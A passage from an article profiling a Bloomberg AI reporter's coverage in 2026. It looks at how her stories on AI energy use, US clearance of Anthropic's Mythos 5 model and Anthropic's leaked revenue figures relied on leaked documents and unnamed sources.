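Even the study's lower figures apply only to downloadable models available in 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini service used 0.24 watt-hours. The DeepSeek model's total works out to 7.6 watt-hours per prompt with reasoning on, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because the prompts and hardware were different. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and DeepSeek did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

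### Leaked documents and unnamed people

Two of Metz's stories from 2026 relied on unpublished documents that Bloomberg had seen. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) relied on a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief compute officer.

Two weeks earlier the government had barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared that people could get around their safeguards. Anthropic responded by switching both off worldwide. In the letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick allowed it to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but did not mention any change for Fable 5. Although Mythos 5 was the same technology with fewer safeguards, it was meant for a small group of companies defending computer networks and infrastructure, while Anthropic had meant Fable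 5 for everybody.

Anthropic and the Commerce Department both gave statements on the basic facts, but the account of the negotiations depended on leaks from unnamed people. They said that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown had met Lutnick and that Amodei had kept his distance, which reduced friction. These sources had probably taken part in the talks or heard about them from someone who had, and might have had reasons for wanting the story told this way. Wingrove and Metz acknowledged that they did not know what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

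The clearance story was also about the wider industry. OpenAI had limited the release of its own new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, and in March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its AI. Metz, who had written at MIT Technology Review about whether people would want new devices, was now covering government decisions about whether they could have new AI models.

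In August Metz and Lipschultz reported on documents that Anthropic had prepared for prospective investors. According to *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026), the company's revenue was $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It also had a positive adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out certain costs. Anthropic declined to comment. The reporters warned that the figures were preliminary and could change. A company seeking investment also has an incentive to present its results favourably.

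They were also cautious about comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. Both companies quote a run rate, which converts recent revenue into a yearly figure. Anthropic's had passed $47 billion in May and OpenAI's was more than $40 billion, though the two may have calculated it differently. Two days later, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) credited Bloomberg with a newer figure for Anthropic and put the company ahead of OpenAI, but its opening summary did not repeat the warning. On 26 October Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its sale of shares, so investors no longer had to depend on leaks.

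### Conference interviews and current post

Metz also appears on stage with executives. HumanX lists a 2026 session with Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, about agents in business and the security and privacy they require, in addition to her session with Narayanan on OpenAI. The organisers recommended both sessions to people in corporate strategy, and the OpenAI session also to investors, startup founders and salespeople. They promised that Narayanan would "pull back the curtain" on a company working at an "industry-leading pace". Metz may have been more sceptical in person, but an executive who agrees to appear at a conference knows the subject in advance and can prepare for it, unlike Lutnick when his letter reached Bloomberg.

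Metz very probably still covers AI for Bloomberg. HumanX's page advertising its March 2027 conference lists her as "AI Reporter" there. Her latest known byline is on the Anthropic revenue story of 15 August 2026. Fortune's list of her stories showed nothing newer by late October, but the same list has a gap of more than six months between December 2025 and June 2026, so the recent gap is no sign that she has left.
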